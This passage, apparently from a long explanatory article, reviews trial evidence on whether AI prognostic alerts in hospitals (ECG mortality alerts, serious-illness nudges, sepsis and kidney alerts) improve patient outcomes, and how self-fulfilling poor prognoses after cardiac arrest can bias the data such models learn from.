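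A doctor who gets the message might test a patient's potassium, find it dangerously high and correct it before the heart stops. Such rescues should reduce deaths from heart causes, and fewer patients did die of heart causes when their doctors got the message, 0.2% of 709 (one or two people) compared with 2.4% of 688 (about 17). That difference accounts for about 15 of the 45 fewer deaths. The other 30 or so were deaths from other causes.

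Intensive care can also help with other conditions, such as severe infection. Still, a tool that reads the heart's electrical activity apparently had most of its effect on deaths that doctors did not attribute to the heart. According to the trial's paper, exactly how this happened is still unknown, which Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, calls the trial's main limitation. He is otherwise enthusiastic and compares the benefit for high-risk patients with that of the most effective treatments in medicine.

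The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. If the alert cut deaths by 7 percentage points, at least 7 of every 100 high-risk patients survived because a doctor changed their care. If doctors changed the care of 20 in every 100, extra tests and an earlier move to intensive care must have saved more than a third of those 20, which would be a remarkably high success rate.

Lin says the alert helped most with patients whose illness was not obvious, because doctors would have given intensive care to the clearly critical ones anyway. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who took no part in the trial, told Merschel that the result may have less to do with the predictions than with the extra time and testing, because patients do better when doctors watch them closely.

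Both explanations can be right, since the program chose the patients whom the doctors then watched. But a hospital deciding what to buy needs to know whether the program's choice of patients or the close watching matters more. If most of the benefit comes from the close watching, a cheaper way of choosing patients might save nearly as many lives.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that the trial's researchers randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. As in REVEAL-HF, what doctors learned from the alerts could have carried over to patients without alerts and made the measured effect too small. But a doctor might also have given an alerted patient time, or the last intensive care bed, that an equally sick patient in the other group then went without, which would make the effect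 look too large. With about 700 high-risk patients in each group, direct competition for a bed was probably uncommon, but the death rates can't rule it out.

A second trial from the same group suggests that ECG alerts do not always lower mortality. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 hospital patients. The program looked for signs that the heart was pumping out too little blood, and an on-screen alert notified the doctor when it found them. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other group. Within 30 days, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the other group had died, with no real difference overall or among high-risk patients.

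This alert was about a diagnosis, and drugs for a weak heart may take more than a month to affect survival. The result is compatible with a 16% fall in the death rate, so it does not contradict the first trial. It is weak evidence against the idea that any message drawing attention to a patient is enough to help.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, another review, records that several of the mortality trial's authors declared financial benefits from the system. Fourteen military hospitals in Taiwan were already using it in 2023. The result could still be right, and randomisation protects it from many kinds of error. But the effect is unexplained and comes from a single trial, so a repeat by an independent team in another country would be more useful than further analysis of the same patients.

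### Prompts to talk about serious illness

Survival is the wrong test for some tools, such as those that prompt serious-illness conversations. In these conversations, a clinician asks a patient what matters most to them and what care they would want if they got worse. The aim is to give the patient care that suits them, whether or not it extends their life.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested predictions of death combined with nudges in cancer care. Nudges are prompts designed to make people more likely to do something without forcing them. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups move from usual practice to the new system at different times, in random order. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and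 colleagues, 2023) studied the approach's longer-term effects.

*Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, the protocol for a later trial, calls nudges that identify high-risk patients a promising way to get clinicians to document more conversations. But these nudges give clinicians the prediction and the prompt together, so an oncologist may start the conversation because the estimate surprised her or because she was reminded to do something she had been putting off.

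In a trial at Duke University, the result depended on the choice of measure. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, randomised 70 hospital doctors into two groups of 35. The doctors cared for 314 patients whom a machine-learning model had identified as being at high risk of death. For each of these patients, doctors in one group received an email and a pager message recommending that they hold and document an advance care planning conversation.

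| Who documented a conversation | With notifications | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The randomised doctor | 34.7% | 19.6% |
| Any clinician | 52.8% | 42.8% |

The first row shows a clear success for the notification, with 15 more conversations per 100 patients. In the second row the gain shrinks to 10, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the doctors who got messages may have held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held. That would change the doctor's behaviour, but the patient would have the same talk with a different person. The talk might be better if it comes from the doctor in charge of the patient's treatment, but a count of notes can't show that.

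The notification also asked doctors to write the conversation down, so some of the increase could come from better records of conversations that would have happened anyway.

Studies without randomisation found larger effects. Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, compared 537 patients and found that those whose doctors got a mortality notification were five times as likely as matched controls to have a documented conversation. Matching accounts only for differences the researchers measured, and a hospital that introduces such a system may well also be encouraging these conversations in other ways.

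*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a pilot study, sent hospital doctors predictions for 42 patients and asked whether they agreed. The doctors agreed that all 42 were at risk of dying in hospital. If they already thought so, the message worked as a reminder, and a less accurate model might have done as well. Alternatively, they may have deferred to the prediction.

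### Whether the conversations change treatment near death

A conversation changes treatment only if the patient wants something different from what she was going to get and her doctors act on it. For example, a notification might prompt the doctor of the 78-year-old woman with heart failure to ask what she would want if she got worse. If she wants every treatment available and was already going to get it, her care stays the same, but the conversation was still useful because her doctor now knows what she wants.

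Conversations of this kind improve patients' mood and quality of life and may reduce their use of health care near the end of life, according to research cited in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*. The lower use of cancer drugs near death in the Tennessee trial is consistent with this, but that result was based on few patients, and the trial arranged a palliative care visit by default, which goes well beyond prompting a conversation.

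Less treatment is also an ambiguous result. A fall in late chemotherapy is good for patients who didn't want it, but bad for those who did and whose doctors had lost hope. The Duke team recorded length of stay and discharge to hospice, which can't distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers would have to compare the care each patient received with the wishes in that patient's notes. SUPPORT came close by measuring whether doctors and patients agreed about resuscitation.

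### Warnings that a patient is getting worse

It is easier to see how deterioration warnings could save lives, because staff respond by promptly visiting a patient who may need urgent treatment. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 adults in four units of a New York hospital. For one group, a program sent alerts to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team of intensive care doctors. For the other, the program produced alerts but sent them to nobody, and the rapid response team came if the patient met the standard criteria for deterioration.

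Patients in the alert group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated to a more intensive level. They were also more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. The study aimed partly to reduce how often patients needed intensive care, and its title includes the phrase "to Prevent Escalation of Care". More escalation may still have been the right result if it came early enough to save lives.

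The researchers did not randomise, so the units could have differed in their patients, staffing or habits before any alert went out. They also had to stop the study early because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The lower death rate is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the same difference in a randomised trial would be.

CONCERN, another early warning system, entered a randomised trial. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a cluster design at two sites, in which groups rather than individual patients are assigned at random. The outcomes include deaths in hospital, cardiac arrests, length of stay and unplanned moves to intensive care. Random assignment guards against the differences between units that weaken the Mount Sinai result, and assigning groups makes a doctor less likely to treat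 some patients with warnings and others without.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses who are worried about a patient leave signs of it throughout the record, such as comments on charts, and that other staff rarely look at these signs. The CONCERN program searches for them and displays a warning to the whole team. Somebody at the bedside therefore already suspects much of what it predicts. Any benefit from a system like this could come from letting doctors know that a nurse is worried, which a hospital might also achieve by making it easier for nurses to call for help.

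*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system that sent alerts first to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor. They passed on about 55% of the alerts, and the patients concerned were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The paper suggests this as one reason deaths fell, along with staff becoming more aware of sepsis in general. If greater awareness was the cause, some patients who never triggered an alert would also have benefited.

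In emergency departments, the evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment is better than the evidence that they save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies and describes a randomised trial in which 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60% without it. Another system cut the time to antibiotics by about 1.8 hours when doctors dealt with the alert promptly, but this figure is hard to interpret because doctors may respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients. Results for survival were inconsistent.

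### Kidney alerts and a signal of harm

An alert tied to an action can also harm patients. The clearest example is alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. These alerts use a simple rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. They detect an injury that has already begun, so they aren't prognostic tools, but for both, the question is whether telling a doctor about a risk improves treatment.

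Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania, with about 1,200 patients in each group. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the alert changed neither the outcome nor the care. Patients did not get more kidney consultations or blood tests, or fewer prescriptions for drugs that harm the kidneys. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* adds that patients on surgical wards had more dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

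In 2021 Wilson's team published a larger trial in six American hospitals. In the non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alerts than under usual care. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* says the trial's results differed substantially between hospitals.

The worse results in non-teaching hospitals could be due to chance, which is a risk when researchers divide a trial by type of hospital. The alert might also have prompted treatment that was wrong for some patients, such as fluids for someone whose heart could not cope with them. Or doctors in non-teaching hospitals might have had fewer kidney specialists to call. The last two explanations are guesses, but either would mean that the same alert can be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another because of what the staff do next.

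*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. After kidney alerts, doctors requested more specialist consultations, used more dialysis and prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Some of this response was evidently helpful, since fewer patients progressed to worse kidney injury, but deaths did not fall.

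The kidney studies also help in judging how much to trust research without randomisation. Seven of the 10 non-randomised trials listed in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* found better outcomes for patients, while the three randomised trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm. This is a reason for caution about the Mount Sinai results and the fivefold rise in conversations.

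### What the systematic reviews add

Reviews published in 2026 find that AI often improves what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence about what happens to patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, by Ong, Johnson and Leeson, found 31 randomised trials with nearly 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but that measure was mostly an intermediate step, such as a process of care. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds followed patients for less than a year.

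Little of this evidence concerns prognosis. The results Ong and colleagues pooled or graded were about image-based decision support, mobile health programmes, detecting heart failure, diagnosing atrial fibrillation and using heart ultrasound. Image-based decision support reduced major cardiovascular events by about a quarter, though the evidence was of low or very low certainty for every outcome.

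In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found 10 randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, but only five tested AI. Eight of the 10 improved at least one process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration. Two reported fewer deaths, and both tested predictive tools, one for sepsis and one for early warning. Prediction therefore does rather better here than its small share of the research would suggest.

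A third review, of 32 cardiology trials, had more favorable results. Its first author, also named Lin, reports that decision support cut deaths from any cause by 16% (95% range 6% to 25%) and that 32 patients would need it to prevent one death. The second figure applies only to very sick patients, because a 16% reduction prevents one death per 32 patients only if about 20% would otherwise die. Among patients like those in the Taiwanese trial, where 4.3% died under usual care, the same reduction would prevent one death per 145 patients or so.

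The Taiwanese trial remains unusual. When it was published in 2024, Topol wrote that he and his colleagues had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI, and none was designed mainly to reduce deaths. The Taiwanese trial is the only randomised trial in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* with a mortality benefit as its main result.

### Separating the prediction from the response

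Nearly all these trials compared usual care with a prediction plus a phone message, a visit, a reminder or a request from the research team. If patients did better, we know that the combination worked in that hospital, but not which part was responsible.

The table shows why this is hard to untangle by comparing four ways of treating 1,000 patients whom a program would flag as high risk. The numbers are invented, though the death rates in the first and last rows are similar to those in Taiwan.

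| What happens | Deaths per 1,000 flagged patients |
| --- | --- |
| Usual care | 230 |
| Doctors see the prediction, with no extra response | 225 |
| Extra care for patients whom staff choose in the ordinary way | 200 |
| Extra care for patients whom the program chooses | 160 |

A trial that compared the last row with the first would find 70 fewer deaths, but the extra care would prevent 30 of them without the program. The program alone prevents only 5 deaths, as the second row shows, but once the extra care exists, using the program to choose who gets it prevents another 40. The value of a prediction therefore depends on the response that goes with it.

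The comparison between the last two rows is the useful one for a hospital that could provide extra care anyway. Both groups would get the same messages, staff time and number of visits, and only the method of choosing patients would differ. The comparison group could use an older warning score, or doctors and nurses could name the patients who worry them. This comparison could settle Khera's doubt about the Taiwanese trial. If doctors in the comparison group gave just as much extra care but saved fewer patients, the program's choices must have been better.

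Another possible control is a sham alert, which asks the doctor to review a patient picked at random. This would show how much of the benefit comes from interrupting the doctor and making her look again. Lin's review lists the shortage of such controls as a limitation of the existing trials. A sham alert that claimed a high risk of death would be a lie and could lead to dangerous treatment, so both groups would need a neutral message, such as "please review this patient today".

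Some studies have varied one part of the intervention. The trial in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* included 4,450 patients at high risk of dying within six months and tested nudges to clinicians, patients or both. Nudging both led to a marginal improvement in documented conversations compared with an active control. Because an algorithm had picked out the high-risk patients in every group, the trial measured the effect of the nudges and provides very little evidence about the effect of the algorithm.

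Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, compared three machine-learning models and an established mortality score as triggers for the same alert, which was meant to prompt a conversation about the goals of care. They used a decision model to calculate the expected results and did not test the alerts on patients. This kind of calculation is a cheap way to find out whether a better model is likely to matter before a hospital runs a trial.

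*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found that sepsis alerts based on machine learning appeared to do better than those based on fixed rules. That supports the idea that the quality of the prediction matters, but the comparison is between different studies, and the hospitals using machine learning may also have had more staff or better routines.

The Mount Sinai study came closest to the right comparison, because both groups had a rapid response team and units without the new alerts still used the older criteria. If the researchers had assigned units at random and kept the number of visits the same in both groups, they could have measured how many lives the program's choice of patients saved.

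## When a poor prognosis leads to less treatment

Doctors in the Taiwanese ECG trial gave patients more care when their predicted risk of death was high, but doctors treating severe brain damage often respond to a poor prognosis by giving less. They may switch off a ventilator, write an order not to resuscitate or decide against an operation. A poor prognosis can then be self-fulfilling. Most of the evidence predates machine learning and concerns doctors' own judgement or simple points scores. It still matters for newer programs because they are trained on the records of those patients.

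### How a prediction comes true

Suppose a man of 60 collapses and paramedics restart his heart. He reaches intensive care in a coma and on a ventilator. On the second day his doctor finds weak reflexes and very little electrical activity in his brain, and concludes that he will almost certainly not wake. She tells his family, who say he would never want to live on a machine. The team withdraws the ventilator and he dies within the hour. The hospital's records will show a poor prognosis followed by a death.

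The doctor may have been right, but the man's death is not evidence that she was, because he would have died without the ventilator whether or not his brain could have recovered. Only his waking up could have proved her wrong, and withdrawing the ventilator ruled that out.

If she was wrong, her mistake can then spread. After 20 such deaths, she will be more confident about the next patient with weak reflexes. Researchers who study the hospital's records will find that weak reflexes on the second day predict death, and a program trained on those records will make the same prediction. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* and warn that it leaves the true course of recovery largely unknown.

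If the doctor had instead wrongly expected the man to wake, she would have continued treatment and seen that he didn't. Doctors in this position therefore get much more feedback when they are too optimistic than when they are too pessimistic.

The same thing can happen without a formal decision to withdraw treatment. A team that expects a patient to die may not offer dialysis when his kidneys fail, or may treat a chest infection less vigorously. If he dies, his record will give organ failure as the cause, with no sign that the prognosis contributed.

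### Computer predictions after head injury

In the 1993 Lancet head-injury study, Murray and colleagues gave doctors computer predictions and measured how intensively they treated each patient. Patients with the worst predictions got less intensive care, which is the most direct evidence that a computer's prognosis can reduce treatment.

This is very different from REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED, where doctors hardly responded to a prognosis. A likely reason is that doctors treating a severe head injury already have to decide how much intensive care to give, and the chance of recovery is directly relevant to that decision. A doctor in an emergency department who sees a mortality score for a patient with pneumonia usually doesn't have to make that decision.

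Less intensive care is not necessarily worse. If the predictions were right, doctors spared dying patients some useless procedures, but if some were wrong, patients who could have lived may have died. Measuring the intensity of care can't show which happened. The study is still good evidence that doctors don't simply ignore computer predictions, at least when deciding how intensively to treat patients.

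### Early decisions after a brain haemorrhage

An intracerebral haemorrhage is bleeding inside the brain, and many patients arrive in hospital barely conscious. In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (2001), Becker, Baxter and Cohen studied how withdrawing treatment affects patients with this condition. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of a patient's outcome. Some patients in categories that doctors traditionally regarded as hopeless made a reasonable neurological recovery with aggressive treatment.

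The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors are most likely to withdraw support from the sickest patients, who would have done worst anyway. The second is stronger, because if some patients in a supposedly hopeless category recover, being in that category doesn't prove that treatment is futile.

Scores for predicting death after a haemorrhage have the same problem, because their developers used records of patients whose doctors had sometimes limited treatment early. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the scores do not adjust for these limits and so may be too pessimistic, particularly for more severe haemorrhages.

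Morgenstern and colleagues tested one of these, the ICH Score, at five hospitals in 2015. According to UMEM's *Prognostication in intracerebral hemorrhage*, they followed patients with reduced consciousness who had full medical care for at least five days after the bleed. The University of Maryland School of Medicine reports that 148 of 417 patients with reduced consciousness had a do-not-resuscitate order before the fifth day. It also reports that 20.2% of the 109 patients in the study who had full care died within 30 days, "29.8% less" than the score predicted. The predicted death rate was therefore 50% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 29% if it is proportional.

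The score predicted too many deaths among these 109 patients under either interpretation. But they were only about a quarter of those with reduced consciousness, and families and doctors had probably chosen early do-not-resuscitate orders for many of the worst cases. The score accounts for some of that severity, but not for everything a doctor can see at the bedside. We therefore can't use the difference between predicted and actual deaths to work out how many deaths the early orders caused.

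A do-not-resuscitate order covers only what staff should do if the patient's heart stops. But a nurse or junior doctor may take it as a sign that the patient is dying and call for help less readily. Pessimism among staff may even affect patients without an order, since the same staff decide how aggressively to treat everyone in the unit.

### Early withdrawal after cardiac arrest

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in patients who, like the 60-year-old man, remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Under current guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment on the basis of a poor neurological prognosis. Before then, no sign or test reliably rules out a good recovery.

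Doctors often acted sooner, according to an analysis of ROC PRIMED, a resuscitation trial at 151 North American hospitals between 2007 and 2009. Of 4,265 patients who survived at least an hour in hospital, 1,626 died after doctors withdrew or limited treatment on neurological grounds. For 919 of them, doctors did so within about three days. Guidelines at the time were less strict and accepted some combinations of signs as early as 24 hours after the arrest.

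Nobody can observe what would have happened to those 919 patients with longer treatment, so the researchers matched 916 of them with similar patients whose doctors had not withdrawn treatment early. They matched on age, other illnesses, heart rhythm, the duration of resuscitation and several other factors. Of these comparison patients, 25% survived to leave hospital, and 16% did so with no more than moderate disability.

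The researchers then scaled this up to the whole United States:

167,000 cardiac arrests treated by ambulance crews × 25% surviving to hospital × 22% with early withdrawal × 25% who might have survived ≈ 2,300 deaths a year

About 1,500 of those people might have survived and made a good recovery, but this estimate depends mostly on the last percentage.

The 25% estimate assumes that the matching captured every important difference between the two groups. But the matching didn't include reflexes, brain scans or EEGs, which doctors use to decide that a patient won't wake. If the patients with early withdrawal had worse results on these tests, fewer than 25% would have survived with continued treatment, and the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because doctors later withdrew treatment from some of the matched patients, and more of them might have lived if treatment had continued.

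The odds of early withdrawal also varied by hospital. In a typical pair, they were about 60% higher at one hospital than at the other, and the researchers could explain little of this difference. Some of it may reflect how ill the patients were or what they wanted, but local habit probably played a part too.

*Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019) reports a similar result in another group of patients. Doctors withdrew treatment early from 459 of them, and the researchers estimated that 19% of these patients would otherwise have had a good outcome. The agreement is reassuring, but this study also relied on matching and could have missed the same kinds of difference.

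Elmer and colleagues used expert judgement instead of matching. They reviewed 1,431 patients at one American centre who had died after treatment was withdrawn, from organ failure, or after another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four specialists, from a pool of 38, examined each case in detail and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

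| Specialists' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| All below 1% | 518 (36.2%) |
| Some below 1%, others 1% or more | 686 (47.9%) |
| All 1% or more | 227 (15.9%) |

The paper's summary combines the last two rows and reports that 63.8% of the patients were "believed to have had a chance of recovery". Patients were counted in this group if even one specialist put their chance at 1% or more. Every specialist put the chance below 10% for 85.8% of the patients, and all of them put it at 10% or more for only 18 patients. Most of the patients were probably going to die, but doctors could be nearly certain of this for only about a third of them.

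The specialists also knew that each patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they were trained on medical literature that the self-fulfilling cycle may have distorted. But whichever of them were right, they often disagreed even with the full record and plenty of time, so a doctor at the bedside on the second day has little reason to be certain.

### Countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

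The best way to learn what happens to patients with a poor prognosis is to follow them where doctors continue treatment. Doctors rarely withdraw life-sustaining treatment in South Korea and some parts of Italy. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares patients there with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors withdrew treatment on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest.

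The researchers counted how many of the European guideline's signs of a poor outcome each patient had. These signs include absent reflexes in the pupils and corneas, certain EEG patterns and severe damage on a brain scan. Under the guideline, a poor outcome is likely when a patient has at least two. The researchers then matched patients who had the same number of signs and a similar likelihood of withdrawal. A good recovery meant being independent in basic daily activities after six months.

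| Matched patients | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery with continued treatment | Severe disability with continued treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more signs, Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 |
| Two or more signs, Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 | 41 of 298 |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 | 37 of 166 |

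Withdrawing treatment from patients with two or more signs apparently did not prevent any good recoveries. Across both countries, 413 patients in the study had at least two signs and continued treatment, and none recovered well. A true recovery rate as high as 0.9% could still produce that result by chance. Medical staff say they want the rate to be below roughly 1 in 1,000 before withdrawing treatment. To show that it is, researchers would need about 3,700 such patients without a single good recovery.

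The lower two rows are much more worrying. They cover every matched patient, although the abstract describes them as results for patients with an uncertain prognosis. About half of the matched patients had two or more signs, and none of those recovered well. Among those with fewer than two recorded signs, about 37% of the Korean patients and 46% of the Italian patients recovered well. Almost no similar patients in the trials recovered well when their doctors withdrew treatment.

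These percentages may exaggerate the harm, because doctors could have had good reasons for withdrawal that the data didn't include. When all the eligible patients were matched, including those whose treatment was not withdrawn, 31% to 32% recovered well in both kinds of setting. If withdrawal had prevented recovery on a huge scale, fewer patients should have recovered well in the trials. But the comparison could miss a smaller effect. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 88 more of the trial patients would have recovered well without withdrawal, which is only about 3% of the 2,768 who were eligible. Other differences between the groups could hide an effect of that size.

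Even in South Korea, a poor prognosis may influence care. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who don't withdraw treatment may still give less of any treatment they consider useless. Some of the 413 patients might have done better if everyone had expected them to live.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. The study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well, and eight of those had no symptoms.

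A one-in-three chance of a good recovery after three days in a coma is probably too high an estimate for such patients in general, because the 39 patients excluded for early withdrawal had test results as bad as, or worse than, those of the patients who did badly. If none of the 39 could have recovered well, the overall rate would have been 33 in 140, or about 24%.

### The case for limiting treatment

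Doctors may still have good reason to stop treatment. In Lagebrant's study, none of the patients with two or more signs recovered well when treatment continued, but 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability. Some people in this condition are awake but depend on others for everything, while others open their eyes without showing any awareness. Many people say in advance that they would refuse treatment that could only keep them alive like this, so a doctor who continues it to avoid a mistake may be ignoring the patient's wishes.

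Lagebrant and colleagues add that withdrawing treatment can spare families a long period of uncertainty and free up intensive care for patients who could benefit. The second argument carries some risk, because a doctor who is short of beds could see a prognosis as worse than it is. But intensive care for someone who can't recover still takes staff and equipment away from patients who might.

Goetze and colleagues say that in the German hospitals, decisions to withdraw treatment depended mainly on factors other than test results, such as patients' wishes, previous health and other illnesses. If the man of 60 had left written instructions refusing long-term ventilation, his doctor could respect them even if his chance of waking were 10%. She would use the prognosis to judge whether his instructions applied, but he would have decided what risk was acceptable.

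Outside intensive care, doctors tend to overestimate how long terminally ill patients will live, which fits Mak's complaint that they overtreat people at the end of life. An oncologist who expects a patient to live for a year may suggest another round of chemotherapy, and the patient may spend much of her last month in hospital with side effects. An accurate prediction that she has six weeks to live would let her refuse the treatment. This is the reason, and a good one, for the trials that prompted serious-illness conversations.

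The same software could therefore help in an oncology clinic, where an accurate but poor prognosis may correct a doctor's optimism. It could also do harm in intensive care, where such a prognosis may reinforce pessimism that nobody has been able to test.

According to estimates from ROC PRIMED, for every 100 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early, continuing might have led to good recoveries for 16 and survival with serious disability for 9. The other 75 would have died in hospital anyway. People differ on whether a 16% chance of a good recovery is worth longer treatment and the risk of serious disability, and a family told only that there is "no hope" can't make that choice.

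When the prognosis is uncertain, doctors have a strong reason to continue treatment and wait, because they can reconsider that decision later but cannot reverse a death. The risk of waiting is that a patient who starts breathing without help may survive in a condition he would have refused, and doctors would no longer have a ventilator to withdraw.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a poor outcome. Elmer and colleagues classified patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others as having a good outcome, because most such patients go on improving. In many other studies, the same condition counts as a poor outcome if it persists after three or six months. In Goetze's study, the 68 poor outcomes included 43 deaths, 16 cases of severe disability and 9 of moderately severe disability. When a program predicts a 90% chance of a "poor outcome", that figure may cover conditions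 that patients would regard very differently.

### What AI models learn from these deaths

A program that predicts recovery learns from past patients whose outcomes its developers have labelled good or poor. When a patient died after doctors withdrew treatment, the developers don't know which label is right, because his record doesn't show whether he would have recovered with continued treatment.

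Suppose that, of 100 past patients, 30 woke, 20 died despite full treatment and 50 died after doctors withdrew treatment. If the developers label all 50 as poor outcomes, the program learns from a group in which 30% woke. If they leave out the 50, who were the patients who looked worst, the figure rises to 60%. If specialists judge that 5 of the 50 would have woken with continued treatment, the figure is 35%. Nobody can check which figure is closest to the truth.

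Elmer and colleagues say that most research has treated every death after withdrawal as a poor outcome. Some developers had no alternative because their hospital data did not record withdrawal. This was the case for *A Physiology-Driven Computational Model for Post-Cardiac Arrest Outcome Prediction* (2020), which acknowledges that self-fulfilling predictions could have affected its results.

This makes high accuracy hard to interpret. The review *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes a neural network that analysed five minutes of EEG recorded 12 hours after a cardiac arrest. It identified 58% of the patients who had a poor outcome, without wrongly flagging anyone who had a good one. But if a doctor withdrew treatment from a patient who could have woken, and the developers labelled his death a poor outcome, a pessimistic prediction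 for him would count as correct. The network could therefore be wrong about some patients and still have a false positive rate of zero.

*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) describes a model that treats waking, withdrawal of treatment and death from other causes as competing risks, meaning that once one happens, the others can't. It updates its prediction as more EEG data arrives. For the man of 60, such a model might give a 15% chance of waking, a 60% chance of withdrawal and a 25% chance of death from another cause. His doctor could then see that the largest number is a forecast of what doctors will do. The 15% still depends on current practice, because some patients whose treatment is withdrawn might have woken if it had continued.

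*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) tested the effect of different labelling choices with data from an American hospital. Models built with different assumptions performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known, but gave very different predictions for those whose outcomes were unknown. A developer could report good accuracy with any of these models, but the choice could determine what the software predicts for the patients whose treatment is in question.

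*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses specialists' estimates of what would have happened if treatment had continued. This seems better than assuming that every patient was beyond help. But a program trained this way would learn any pessimism the specialists share. The specialists in Elmer's study also often disagreed about whether a patient's chance of recovery was at least 1%.

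There is little direct evidence on whether AI predictions change decisions to limit treatment. Doctors in MARS-ED changed hardly any plans, but few emergency patients are in the position of the man of 60. The preprint on mortality alerts linked doctors' agreement with an alert to changes in resuscitation status, but couldn't show that one caused the other.

The closest evidence from neurological intensive care concerns a test that did not use AI. In *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring*, Wieske, Hoogland and colleagues compared care before and after a hospital introduced continuous EEG for patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest. Doctors could correctly predict the outcome for more patients, but the researchers saw no change in the care that followed. They warn that self-fulfilling predictions may have affected the results, since a poor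 prognosis that leads doctors to withdraw treatment will tend to count as correct.

### Waiting periods and independent tests

Guidelines for cardiac arrest deal with uncertain prognosis mainly by requiring doctors to wait and to use more than one kind of evidence. Under the European guideline, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the arrest before making a neurological prognosis. They must allow for the effects of sedative drugs, which can make a patient seem more deeply unconscious than he is. They should then combine an examination of the patient with EEG and other tests of the nervous system, blood tests and brain scans. If the results don't clearly point to a poor outcome, they should observe the patient and test again.

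Goetze's results show why repeating tests matters. The first examination of the reflexes indicated a poor prognosis for 18.2% of the patients who later recovered well. With the last examination in the first two weeks, this fell to 3%. For EEG, it fell from 10% to zero. One patient who recovered well had two unfavourable results in the first week, but neither was unfavourable by the second week. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable results in the second week recovered well, though 16 patients are too few to rule out such a recovery.

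This caution leaves many families without an answer. Fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly had two unfavourable results by the second week. Doctors who followed the rule strictly would have had to keep treating most of the others while unsure of their prognosis. Goetze and colleagues found that a structured assessment of patients' behaviour, repeated over two weeks, helped identify who was recovering. They also cite guidelines on prolonged unconsciousness that advise doctors not to assume in the first 28 days that every patient has a poor prognosis.

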